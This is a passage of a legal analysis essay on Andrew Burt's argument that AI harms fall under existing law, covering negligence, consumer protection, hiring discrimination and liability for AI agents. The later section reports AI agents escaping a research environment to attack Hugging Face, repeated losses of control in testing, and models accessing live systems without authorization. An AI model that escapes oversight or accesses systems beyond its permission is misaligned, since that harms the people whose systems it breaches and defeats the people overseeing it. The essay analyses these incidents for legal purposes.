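# Andrew Burt on legal liability for harms caused by AI systems

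## Who Andrew Burt is and why he treats AI risk as legal risk

Andrew Burt is an American lawyer who runs Luminos.AI, a company that makes software for checking AI systems for legal problems. Since 2020 he has argued that the risks a company takes on with AI are mostly legal, that laws older than AI already apply to much of the harm, and that companies should test and document their systems before anyone sues. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm by paying damages or a fine, or by changing one's conduct. Burt holds that AI is worth buying because it can make decisions in bulk, and that this same capacity creates liability.

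### A lawyer among data scientists

Burt earned his law degree from Yale in 2014 and advised the head of the FBI's Cyber Division on policy, according to *Andrew Burt*, his profile at the law firm ZwillGen. He then spent six years at Immuta, a data governance company, where he was chief legal officer and built a team of lawyers to automate compliance rules. In a 2026 podcast from Red Clover Advisors, a privacy consultancy, he said he had long been "the only lawyer in a room full of data scientists".

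His law firm grew out of that position. He and the data scientist Patrick Hall, then at the software company H2O.ai, officially launched bnh.ai, short for "Burt and Hall", in Washington in March 2020, though Burt dates its founding to 2019. Burt said in VentureBeat's *bnh.ai is a new law firm focusing only on AI* that legal expertise "on its own is not sufficient". He chose Washington because, by his account, it was the only place in the country that accepted a law firm with a non-lawyer at its head. The firm later took the name Luminos.Law. ZwillGen, a Washington technology law firm, bought it in a deal that closed on December 31, 2024, according to Andrews in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*. The public announcement followed on January 8, according to Bloomberg Law's *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025). The sale did not include Luminos.AI,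 a separate company that Burt and the Immuta co-founder Mike Schiller had already set up.

Burt therefore sells services built on the view that AI risk is legal risk. In *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package*, Burt (2026) told companies they need a governance program "that protects them from legal liability" and software to automate it, and offered both. ZwillGen, where he is now a legal adviser, wrote the policies in that package and discloses that one of its affiliates has invested in his company. This financial interest matters most where he ranks or forecasts risks without giving figures.

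In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published a voluntary guide for organizations that want to identify, measure and manage AI risks. Accounts of Burt's role in it differ. A company press release, LuminosAI's *Luminos.AI Becomes First Vendor Certified*, calls him one of its co-authors, and an investor's profile, M13's *Meet LuminosAI*, credits him with co-authoring "the US government's AI rulebook". Burt was more modest on the podcast, where he said his firm brought practical experience and "kind of got tagged in as researchers".

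The evidence for Burt's part in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is his own account and statements by his company and its investor. The framework names no individual authors, and NIST's website, *AI Risk Management Framework*, credits more than 240 contributing organizations. The citation in NIST's *2024 Gold Medal Award* lists seven people for the work, but all are NIST staff, so Burt's absence proves little. Among these NIST documents, only a related report, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), credits him by name, listing him and Hall among its six authors.

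### Four bodies of law

Most of the liability Burt has in mind comes from ordinary law, and four parts of it matter here.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The person who sues has to show that the company did less than a careful company would have, so much of the case depends on what counts as normal good practice.

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by a defective product, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Burt has said little about this area of law, including how courts should decide whether an AI model is defective.

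In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In *What to Do When AI Fails* (O'Reilly, 2020), Burt and Hall cited the FTC's "reasonable security" standard as their example of an existing rule that an AI failure could break, and noted that a company can owe hundreds of millions of dollars for failing to meet it.

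Anti-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment of protected groups in areas such as hiring, housing and credit. A company can break it through disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, or through disparate impact, which means using a practice that has unequal results, even without proof of intent. Disparate impact is especially relevant to AI because a model can pick up a skewed pattern from its training data without anyone at the company intending it.

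### Why liability grows with value

Burt set out his main argument on the day his firm launched, in an interview for BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020). He and Hall added the technical part of the argument in their O'Reilly article a few weeks later.

A lender can buy a model that scores every loan application instead of employing people to read them one at a time. The model is valuable because it handles the volume, but it will sometimes be wrong. Burt and Hall expected errors because a model's accuracy decays as conditions change from those in its training data, its complexity makes faults hard to trace, and its outputs are statistical estimates, some of which will be wrong even when the system works as designed. They wrote that wrong results are "expected features" of machine learning, whereas in ordinary software they are usually bugs.

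The more decisions a model makes, the more people its errors affect. If a model wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred, a lender with a thousand applications wrongs ten people, and a lender with a million wrongs ten thousand. The lender's benefit and the number of possible claimants rise together, which is what Burt meant when he told BigDATAwire that the more value AI adds, the more liability it creates.

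Human loan officers also make many mistakes, and a good model may make fewer. But different officers make different mistakes, while a faulty model repeats the same one on everyone in the same position, with a single company behind it. Burt said that AI "scales power and centralizes power". He forecast many more lawsuits within months, including class actions, in which one case covers many people with the same complaint, and he expected a lot of them to settle fairly quickly. A settlement normally ends a case without a ruling on the merits, so companies could pay a great deal of money while the law stayed about as unclear as before.

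Burt sorted the liabilities into fairness, privacy and security. They might expose a company to regulatory fines, lawsuits or a loss of public trust, though the last is not strictly a liability, since it involves no legal duty. The three categories are incomplete. Burt and Hall's own running example in the O'Reilly article was a medical imaging model that misses malignant tumors. A patient whose cancer goes undiagnosed has not obviously suffered a breach of fairness, privacy or security, and her claim would more naturally rest on negligence or product liability.

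The link between value and liability is also looser than Burt suggested in the interview. He and Hall borrowed the idea of materiality from bank regulation. Materiality is the impact of a model's error multiplied by its probability. A hospital that uses the tumor model alongside other diagnostic tools reduces the impact of a missed tumor, and it may well get more value from the model. By 2026 Burt was making a similar qualification. He said on the podcast that risk depends more on the use than on the model. He contrasted a coding assistant that a developer supervises in a closed test environment with an agent (an AI system that takes actions for a person or company) that sends emails to outsiders. The coding assistant could be worth as much to a company as the agent and expose it to far fewer claims.

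Burt concluded from all this in 2020 that the biggest barrier to adopting AI was no longer technical but legal, because the law wasn't ready for the technology and liability would hold companies back. Burt (2025), in *A Data Scientist and a Lawyer Walk Into… Two Different Bars*, still called the law the biggest barrier, but now because lawyers and engineers work with separate tools. In his example, a lawyer asks whether anyone has tested a model for bias. The data scientist takes a week to reply that nobody has and to ask which tests to run, and the lawyer then has to find out. He said such a review usually takes three to six months.

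His experience with clients is some evidence, but it does not show that law is a bigger barrier than cost, poor data or weak demand. Some of what he has seen suggests the opposite. In AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (January 2023), he said that the market was adopting AI much faster than it could mitigate the harm. In 2026 he described privacy teams that had once had six months' notice of a company's first generative AI system and now had three weeks, or learned that agents were "already out the door". Liability was not stopping those companies. There is a partial explanation in Burt's 2025 essay, where he wrote that a company can either let legal review slow it down or cut the review short. On that reading, the law is a barrier mainly for cautious companies, and he seems to worry about the others.

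### Legal rules and ethical principles

By the time bnh.ai opened, companies, governments and institutes had published dozens of statements of principle for AI, most favoring values such as fairness and transparency. Burt has little patience with them. On the podcast, he listed "heaven forbid, the ethical principles" among the documents that lawyers hand to engineers, and said the principles are hard to translate into engineering. In the 2025 essay, he included debates about ethics among the "nebulous, philosophical ideas" that distract executives from the practical problem.

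An engineer told only to make a hiring model "fair" has nothing to measure, but can quickly check whether the model passes women at a much lower rate than men. Anti-discrimination law supplies measurable questions like this one, along with past cases that show how courts have answered them and regulators who can punish violations. Burt told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that his company built its bias calculator from the language of legal precedent.

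Legal rules are not always so definite, however. The bias report that Burt co-wrote for NIST admits that regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias across consumer finance, housing and employment. In the AIwire interview, he called American law on AI "the Wild West" and said it lacked clear standards, yet in interview highlights from Practice Source he said that "a whole host of laws" can create AI liability right now. These statements are in tension, but both can be true, because a duty of reasonable care binds a company whether or not anybody has worked out what reasonable care means for a chatbot. Still, an engineer told to "take reasonable care" is hardly better off than one told to "be fair", and Burt's complaint on the podcast was about lawyers' memos and policy frameworks as much as about ethics.

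In 2023 he expected the NIST framework to close this gap. He told AIwire that it would "set the standard of care" and that a plaintiff could call a company negligent if its practices were "wildly divergent" from the framework. This is a prediction about what courts will do. NIST made the framework voluntary and meant it to be "law- and regulation-agnostic", but a lawyer can still cite it as evidence of good practice.

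The larger difficulty is that NIST's framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Where no other guidelines exist, it leaves each organization to set a reasonable tolerance. A plaintiff could use the framework to show that a company never measured the bias in its model, but not to show that the bias a company found and accepted was too high.

### Harm that nobody sues over

Treating AI risk as legal risk works best when an injured person knows who injured her and has a law to rely on, but often one of these is missing. Schwartz and colleagues noted that, depending on the application, most Americans probably do not know when they are dealing with AI. A rejected tenant who has never heard of the scoring model will not challenge it. Other harms are too spread out for any one person to bring a case. NIST says AI can harm society, the environment and the planet, and it lists the environmental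 impact of computing among the risks that set AI apart from older software. The law also has gaps. Anti-discrimination law covers only certain traits, so a hiring model that marks people down for an arbitrary trait the law doesn't cover may legally shut them out of work.

A company could therefore be legally safe and still do damage. Voluntary guidance can at least name harms that seldom produce a plaintiff, such as misinformation and climate damage, but it is open to political revision. According to NIST, the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

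In the 2026 podcast, Burt said the point of his work is not only to keep companies out of court but "let's not do bad things", and he linked the two aims by saying that "you get sued if you do a bad thing". The first aim he could not reduce to law, since "let's not do bad things" is an ethical principle, no easier to turn into code than the ones he dismisses. His claim about getting sued is true of some harms, such as a biased lending model that a regulator investigates, but false of the tenant who never finds out. Burt's other comments in the same conversation suggest that such exceptions are common. He said AI incidents "happen all the time", yet he thought it would take some big failures and very serious fines before companies got their act together. Companies would already have done so if harm reliably led to lawsuits.

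Burt gave a better answer when he talked to the IAPP about bias testing and described the legal thresholds as "not the ceiling, it's the floor". In his view, companies should meet them first and then add methods from current research. This allows for harms the law misses, but fear of liability gives a company no reason to do more than the law requires, and Burt says in the M13 profile that some of his customers arrive at the "let's not get sued" level.

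## Which existing laws cover AI harms, and which company answers for them

Burt's argument that existing laws already cover AI depends on two premises. The first is that laws against deception, discrimination and carelessness apply to conduct and its results, whatever tool a company uses. The second is that running an AI system is the company's own conduct. If both are true, a company is responsible for a harmful decision by its software much as it would be for one by its staff, and legislatures don't need to pass laws that mention AI first.

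In 2025, Congress was considering a bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed at AI. Burt (2025), in *Understanding the "Big Beautiful Bill's" Impact on AI Liabilities*, thought its effect would be smaller than it looked. Federal laws on discrimination in housing, employment and finance would still apply, as would those on unfair, deceptive and fraudulent business practices, and any law that treats AI and other tools alike. When a company has an AI agent talk to a consumer or drive a car, Burt wrote, the agent is "subject to the same laws that would govern a human being".

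In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar view of English law, concluding that it can largely deal with AI harm without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The taskforce pointed to contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation. An injured person could still lose under any of these, because each requires its own proof, and Burt's premises fit some bodies of law better than others.

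### Deceptive claims about accuracy

Consumer protection law fits AI harms best. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, a hallucination being something the model made up. The Texas attorney general investigated and found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate", according to his office's September 2024 press release. He said they may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

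Texas needed no AI statute to reach its settlement with Pieces, because the attorney general relied on the state's general law against deceptive trade practices, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explained in *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement*. The settlement carried no financial penalty and runs for five years, though Pieces may ask to end it after one. Whenever the company advertises an accuracy figure, it must either define the figure and disclose how it is calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers what type of data or models it used in training, what the product is for, and its known or reasonably knowable limitations and misuses.

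Pieces objected to how the attorney general announced the settlement. In a statement that Alder carried in *The HIPAA Journal*, the company said the agreement dealt only with its reporting of hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. It added that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations by risk. That last point is fair. Without an agreed meaning of "severe", nobody outside the company could check the figure, which may be why Texas required Pieces to publish its definition and method instead of holding it to a particular error rate.

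Burt's company, Luminos, has published two differing accounts of the Pieces case under a team byline. *A Landmark Case in Texas on GenAI Accuracy* (2025) correctly describes the auditor as an alternative to disclosure. *Old Laws Still Apply* (2026) says that the attorney general filed a complaint and that Pieces now needs third-party or independent verification for its public claims. The attorney general announced an investigation and an agreement but did not mention a complaint, and the agreement does not require Pieces to use an auditor. The later post also omits the word "severe" from the rate Pieces advertised, which makes the company's promise sound much broader than it was.

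The team told companies outside Texas that the case applies to them too. The settlement binds only Pieces, but the practical advice is reasonable because other attorneys general have similar powers under their own states' laws. The case is solid support for Burt's argument, but it was an easy one. People at Pieces chose to advertise the figure, so nobody had to decide whether a model's output counts as the company's conduct, and Texas did not have to show that a hallucination had hurt a patient. The company also settled, so no court tested the state's reading of the law.

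### Unequal results in hiring

Disparate impact is a harder test because the model's output is the problem. Disparate impact law concerns how a practice affects different groups, and an employer cannot defend itself by saying that the software made the selection.

If a screening model advances 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6. Under a federal guideline that Schwartz and colleagues quote, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. In its guidance, the federal agency that polices workplace discrimination applied disparate impact to the software employers use to hire, promote and fire (EEOC, 2025).

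A ratio of 0.6 is evidence but not proof. If ten men and ten women applied, the model advanced five men and three women, and chance could easily explain the gap. If a thousand of each applied, it advanced 500 men and 300 women, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Courts therefore look at statistical significance, though Schwartz and colleagues note that federal appeals courts disagree on whether the gap must also be large enough to matter in practice. Even if the gap meets the court's standard, an employer can argue that the model validly measures something the job requires.

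A ratio above 0.8 does not make a company safe from liability either. A model that advances 50% of men and 42.5% of women scores 0.85, but with ten thousand applicants of each sex, 750 fewer women get through. The 0.8 threshold is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, though Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that people who build fairness tests often use it to measure compliance with the law. They call it a crude test that flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones. Burt has described legal thresholds as a floor for bias testing, but this one is too unreliable to serve that purpose, and a data scientist who tunes a model until it reaches 0.8 may still leave the company open to a claim.

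Disability law relies even less on comparing groups' pass rates. An applicant can have a claim if an assessment screened her out because of her disability, even when disabled applicants as a group pass at the same rate as everyone else. Schwartz and colleagues, including Burt, warned that comparing groups may miss this kind of bias, and that an employer that closes the gap between groups must still make reasonable accommodations.

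The more immediate difficulty is enforcement. Banks, Charles and Overton (2026) count the Trump administration's turn against disparate impact among the short-term obstacles to dealing with discriminatory AI. *When Machines Discriminate*, from the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, says the federal government has abandoned the doctrine but stresses that it remains the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips expects federal agencies to bring few or no new disparate-impact cases over AI hiring tools, and state agencies and private plaintiffs to bring more.

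Burt's 2025 list of federal laws that still cover AI is accurate, but it doesn't address who will enforce them. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute, so an administration can decline to use it but can't repeal it. When that happens, the loss falls mostly on people who don't know they have a claim. A federal agency can investigate a hiring tool that no rejected applicant has heard of, but a private suit needs an applicant who suspects the tool and a lawyer willing to take the case. Banks and colleagues also doubt the doctrine itself, arguing that AI may reinforce group inequalities in ways current law is poorly equipped to handle.

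### Negligence and defective products

Burt has said little about negligence and even less about product liability, the two bodies of law that a physically injured person would be most likely to use. He discusses neither in his 2025 essay or on the 2026 podcast, and his clearest statement about negligence is still his prediction that the NIST framework would set the standard of care.

To win a negligence claim, a patient whose tumor an imaging model missed has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this caused her injury, and that an injury of this kind was foreseeable. The duty is easy to show. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and security, explains that everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm. Causation is harder, since she must show that a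 more carefully built model would have caught the tumor and that earlier treatment would have helped. For a product liability claim, a court would first have to accept that a model is a product, and she would then have to prove that it was defective.

Foreseeability has drawn the most debate. AI companies often claim that they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision, and Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, reports the worry that doctrines designed for human conduct may not work on AI. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2024) answers that it seems enough for the general type of risk to be foreseeable, even if nobody could predict how the harm would happen. Burt said on the Red Clover Advisors podcast that AI is probabilistic and "will always do a thing you don't want it to do". His remark supports the contributor's answer, because a company that knows this about AI can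 hardly call a missed tumor unforeseeable.

However, the same fact makes carelessness harder to prove. If even the most careful developer's model misses some tumors, one missed tumor does not show that the developer was careless.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, examines these problems in much more detail than Burt. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He argues that negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers today, since no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Negligence also covers harms that are hard to cover under product liability because nobody sold anything, such as harm from a model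 that a developer runs internally or fails to protect from theft. It also lets courts weigh a model's public benefits, which stricter forms of liability might discourage.

So far this supports Burt's view that existing law applies, but Ramakrishnan also describes cases in which it gives no remedy. Suppose a developer's negligence causes an AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer. A human salesman who did the same could be liable for fraud. But the software is not a legal person, and negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so under current negligence doctrine the customer has no claim against the developer or anyone else. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot draws her into sexualized conversation faces the same obstacle, because the duty to avoid emotional injury is also narrow.

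Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Burt says an agent is subject to the same laws as a human, which is close to the rule Ramakrishnan thinks courts should adopt but have not adopted in these cases. Consumer protection law may cover part of the gap, since it does not depend on a duty of care in negligence.

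A second proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, her family would probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, but the cost of finding it would lower their expected settlement and might stop them from suing. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. That would help this family more than the patient with the missed tumor, because missing a tumor looks like an ordinary error rather than a clear malfunction.

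Courts have had few chances to decide which laws cover AI harms or which company is liable. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025, but Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related suits. Burt had predicted in 2020 that many AI cases would settle fairly quickly.

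The two lawyers disagree about how liability affects companies' behavior. Burt expects the fear of a lawsuit to make companies test their systems. Ramakrishnan thinks it can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which he finds especially troubling because society depends on them to find those risks. He concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation, with government bodies or neutral experts checking the work before harm occurs. Burt's clients mostly use AI in known settings such as hiring and lending, where a company can look up what it is legally expected to measure. Burt's view is more plausible in those settings than for a developer studying dangers that nobody has yet defined.

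### The model and its use

A developer builds an AI system or model, and a deployer puts it to use. On the podcast, Burt complained that companies that want to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, review the contract and the vendor's documents and think they have dealt with the risk. He accepted that models "hold a lot of risk" but said that most of it comes from how they are used. He said the risk depends on whether a person supervises the system and whether it interacts with customers or only with staff.

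Burt contrasts a supervised coding assistant with an agent that emails outsiders. The model's error rate could be the same in both cases, but a programmer can throw away a bad suggestion before it harms anyone, while a false statement in an email reaches someone who can act on it and later sue. Burt's advice is sound for a deployer deciding what to review.

It explains less well who answers for the harm. Ramakrishnan lists several private suits against OpenAI from the second half of 2025. The allegations in one resemble his example of a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. Those in another resemble his example of a chatbot that confirms a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting against him, and the man kills her. Burt could point out that OpenAI is also a deployer here, since it offers its chatbot directly to the public. But people use a general chatbot for almost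 anything, so there is no single use to review. A negligence claim over behavior like this depends on how carefully the developer built and released the model.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a company that sits between the developer and the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's platform to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

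Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The court found this plausible because Workday's customers may have handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The court rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not supported the claim that the company recruited anyone. This reasoning, which is close to Burt's emphasis on use, exposes a vendor to liability because of the work it does for employers, and writing the software would not be enough.

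A later ruling in the case is harder to reconcile with it. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claims proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar complaints can join one suit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believes this was the first such ruling on age discrimination by AI in hiring. Fisher Phillips concluded that courts may treat a screening system as a single policy even when employers use it differently. If they do, the relevant fault may lie in the shared tool. An employer that carefully reviews its own use could miss a pattern that shows up only across hundreds of employers, and Workday is much better placed than any one of them to look for it.

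The case is far from decided. The court has approved notice to potential members and ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. The plaintiffs have since tried to add claims of sex discrimination, and the court granted part of Workday's latest motion to dismiss and denied the rest, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary read a June 2026 ruling as a sign that vendors may not escape liability merely because employers make the final decision. At that point no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday's status as an agent was still in dispute, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*.

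Often both the developer and the deployer will bear some responsibility. Another Lawfare essay argues that developers are usually best placed to find and fix defects, but that a doctor who knowingly relies on a tool with a known error rate should share the blame. The Pieces settlement could lead to shared blame, since a hospital that has read about the product's limitations will find it harder to blame Pieces alone. Vendors and customers can agree by contract which of them will pay, and Smith, Gambrell & Russell expect disputes over this. Such an agreement does not bind the rejected applicant or the injured patient, because they never signed it.

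## AI agents and new AI statutes

The ten-year bar on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would have removed much of the law written for AI, so it was a good test of Burt's view that general law already does most of the regulating of AI. Burt called the bar a "huge, huge setback" for states such as Colorado and Utah, which had passed AI acts in 2024, and for the dozens of others considering new rules. But he thought AI agents would stay regulated. He reasoned that the bar spared laws that apply equally to AI and to everything else, and that an agent that talks to a consumer, buys an item, sends out a marketing campaign or drives a car falls under the laws that govern a person doing the same thing. States could therefore go on enforcing those laws against agents.

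Even if each step of his argument is right, Burt overstated the result when he wrote that agents were "not subject to this ban". An agent can fall under general laws and AI-specific laws at the same time, and the ban would have suspended the AI-specific ones. Driving, Burt's own example, falls under both. Ordinary traffic law assumes that a car has a driver, and many states have added rules for autonomous vehicles, the most common of which requires a person in the driver's seat (Herbosch 2025, *Liability for AI Agents*). That rule does not treat software and people equally, so it would have needed some other exemption to survive the ban.

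The Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision on July 1, 2025, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*. Lawmakers had earlier discussed a five-year version tied to federal broadband funding. It would have let states enforce general laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". That wording was narrower than the exemption Burt relied on. A disparate-impact law covers both human recruiters and screening software, but a vendor could have argued that it places a heavier burden on a product that screens a million applicants. A court would then have had to consider the law's practical effect as well as its text.

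### Laws written for people

Burt's second step, that the laws for people also govern agents, still matters now that the bar is gone. He is right that software has no general exemption from the law. But a law can cover an act and still make nobody liable if it requires a state of mind that only a person can have.

A marketing campaign is the easiest of Burt's examples. Liability for deceptive advertising depends mostly on whether a message misleads customers, and a false claim written by software misleads them just as much as one written by a person.

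Criminal liability is much harder to establish when an AI agent acts. A writer for Just Security explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, which means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of a small securities firm whose AI agent trades when the human traders are unavailable. Suppose the trades illegally manipulate a price. If a human trader had made them knowingly, prosecutors could charge the trader and perhaps the firm. When the agent makes them, the firm is also hard to prosecute, because a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and there may be no employee who intended the manipulation.

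In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might leave nobody liable. Ramakrishnan's example of a sales agent that defrauds a customer illustrates the same gap in civil liability.

This also weakens Burt's reassurance about the ten-year bar. When a general law does not cover an agent because nobody had the required intent, a state can fill the gap with a statute written for AI. The House bill would have stopped states from enforcing such statutes for ten years.

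Agents that shop for their users have also led to litigation. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser agent that shops on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop, in a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, according to a commentary by Wu (2026). On August 5 an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its hacking claim, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A customer who logs in to her own account and buys a kettle is not hacking Amazon, but the district court took a different view when software did it for her. The appeals court's ruling fits Burt's view better, but the dispute shows that using an agent can increase a company's legal exposure as well as leave a gap in the law.

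### Who pays for what an agent does

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. Burt's 2025 essay covers the laws that govern an agent's conduct but doesn't explain who pays when the agent breaks them. *The Agentic AI Liability Gap* (2025), written by his company's team six months later, answers that question. It argues that if you let someone negotiate for you and they make a bad deal, "you're still liable", and that the same applies when the negotiator is an AI agent. The paper draws analogies to employment law, contract law and the duties of people who manage others' affairs.

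The comparison is reasonable for contracts, since a company that lets a negotiator make deals for it usually has to honor them, but it is more doubtful for injuries. Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer generally pays for the harm its employees wrongfully cause on the job, even if the employer was careful. Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks this rule does not fit AI, because current law treats an AI agent as a tool.

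Suppose a courier company's driver carelessly runs over a pedestrian. The company is liable even if it chose and trained him well. If a delivery robot hits her instead, then according to Herbosch she has to show that the company itself was careless in using the robot, or bring a claim against the developer. Replacing the driver with a machine therefore weakens her claim against the company, even though her injury is the same.

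Herbosch would ask whether the company could reasonably rely on the agent. It has to choose an agent that suits the job, supervise it, and reconsider if it performs badly. To decide how much supervision is enough, he uses a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is lower than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

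B < P × L

If a human approval step costs $100,000 and would prevent a 2% chance of a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $200,000, and the company should pay for the step. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is $50,000, and the company can reasonably leave the step out. Someone who then suffers the loss has no negligence claim against the company for omitting it. Under the Luminos team's principle, the company would be liable in both cases.

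Some scholars would give AI agents a limited legal personality so that the agents themselves could owe damages. Herbosch objects that lawmakers would have to define what an agent can legally do, set up an estate for it to pay from, and find a human to represent it. He would rather make developers pay for the harm their agents cause, even if the developers were careful, unless a deployer freely and knowingly took the risk or the public gets much of the benefit. He acknowledges that current law falls short of this.

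The Luminos team cites no cases or statutes for its principle. A business planning its use of agents still risks little by assuming that it will have to pay for harm the agents cause, but an injured person who relies on the same assumption might not be compensated.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment took part, and the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In Burt's examples, a company asks an agent to do a job and the legal question is how the agent does it, but no person had instructed these agents to attack Hugging Face.

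A person who did what OpenAI's AI did would probably have broken the federal hacking law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. But this comparison does not identify anyone to hold liable when an AI does it. The law requires intent, and no court had considered how to find intent when a program breaks in by itself, according to law firms cited by the Independent Tribune. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic also disclosed unauthorized access by its models to the live systems of three organizations during security tests.

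California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He relied on two general state laws, which let him avoid the question of what the agents intended. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state is also seeking civil penalties.

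The case is about decisions people made at OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General, the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had the tests under strict control. On this theory, OpenAI's decision to order the tests can make it liable for an attack it never ordered.

It is harder to say whether a company should be liable for acts it did not expect. In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state is not suing for negligence, but the negligence test is a useful guide. Herbosch, like the Oxford Law Blogs contributor, asks only whether the category of harm was foreseeable. When a company tests models with advanced hacking skills, access to someone else's computers is an obvious category, even if nobody could have predicted which ones. Herbosch expects that greater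 autonomy might one day make even the category of harm unpredictable, but the Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to be an example.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, especially if the labs had identified the challenge before July.

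The allegations about how OpenAI handled the risk are more damaging than the claim that it could have foreseen the attack, because a careful company can foresee an accident, take sensible precautions and still have one. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the testing environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the incidents happened before July, when the company could still have learned from them.

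These are all still allegations. Pusateri said OpenAI has published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. In September, a public interest law nonprofit also filed a private suit against the company over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

If California wins, the case will be good evidence for Burt's broad claim that general law applies to even the newest kinds of AI. It would be weaker evidence for his claim that an agent is subject to the laws that govern a human, because California is treating OpenAI as a business that ran a dangerous operation badly. The state could bring a similar case against a factory that let a toxic chemical escape. The state's penalties also would not compensate Hugging Face, which would need to bring its own claim.

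### State statutes and bills in Congress

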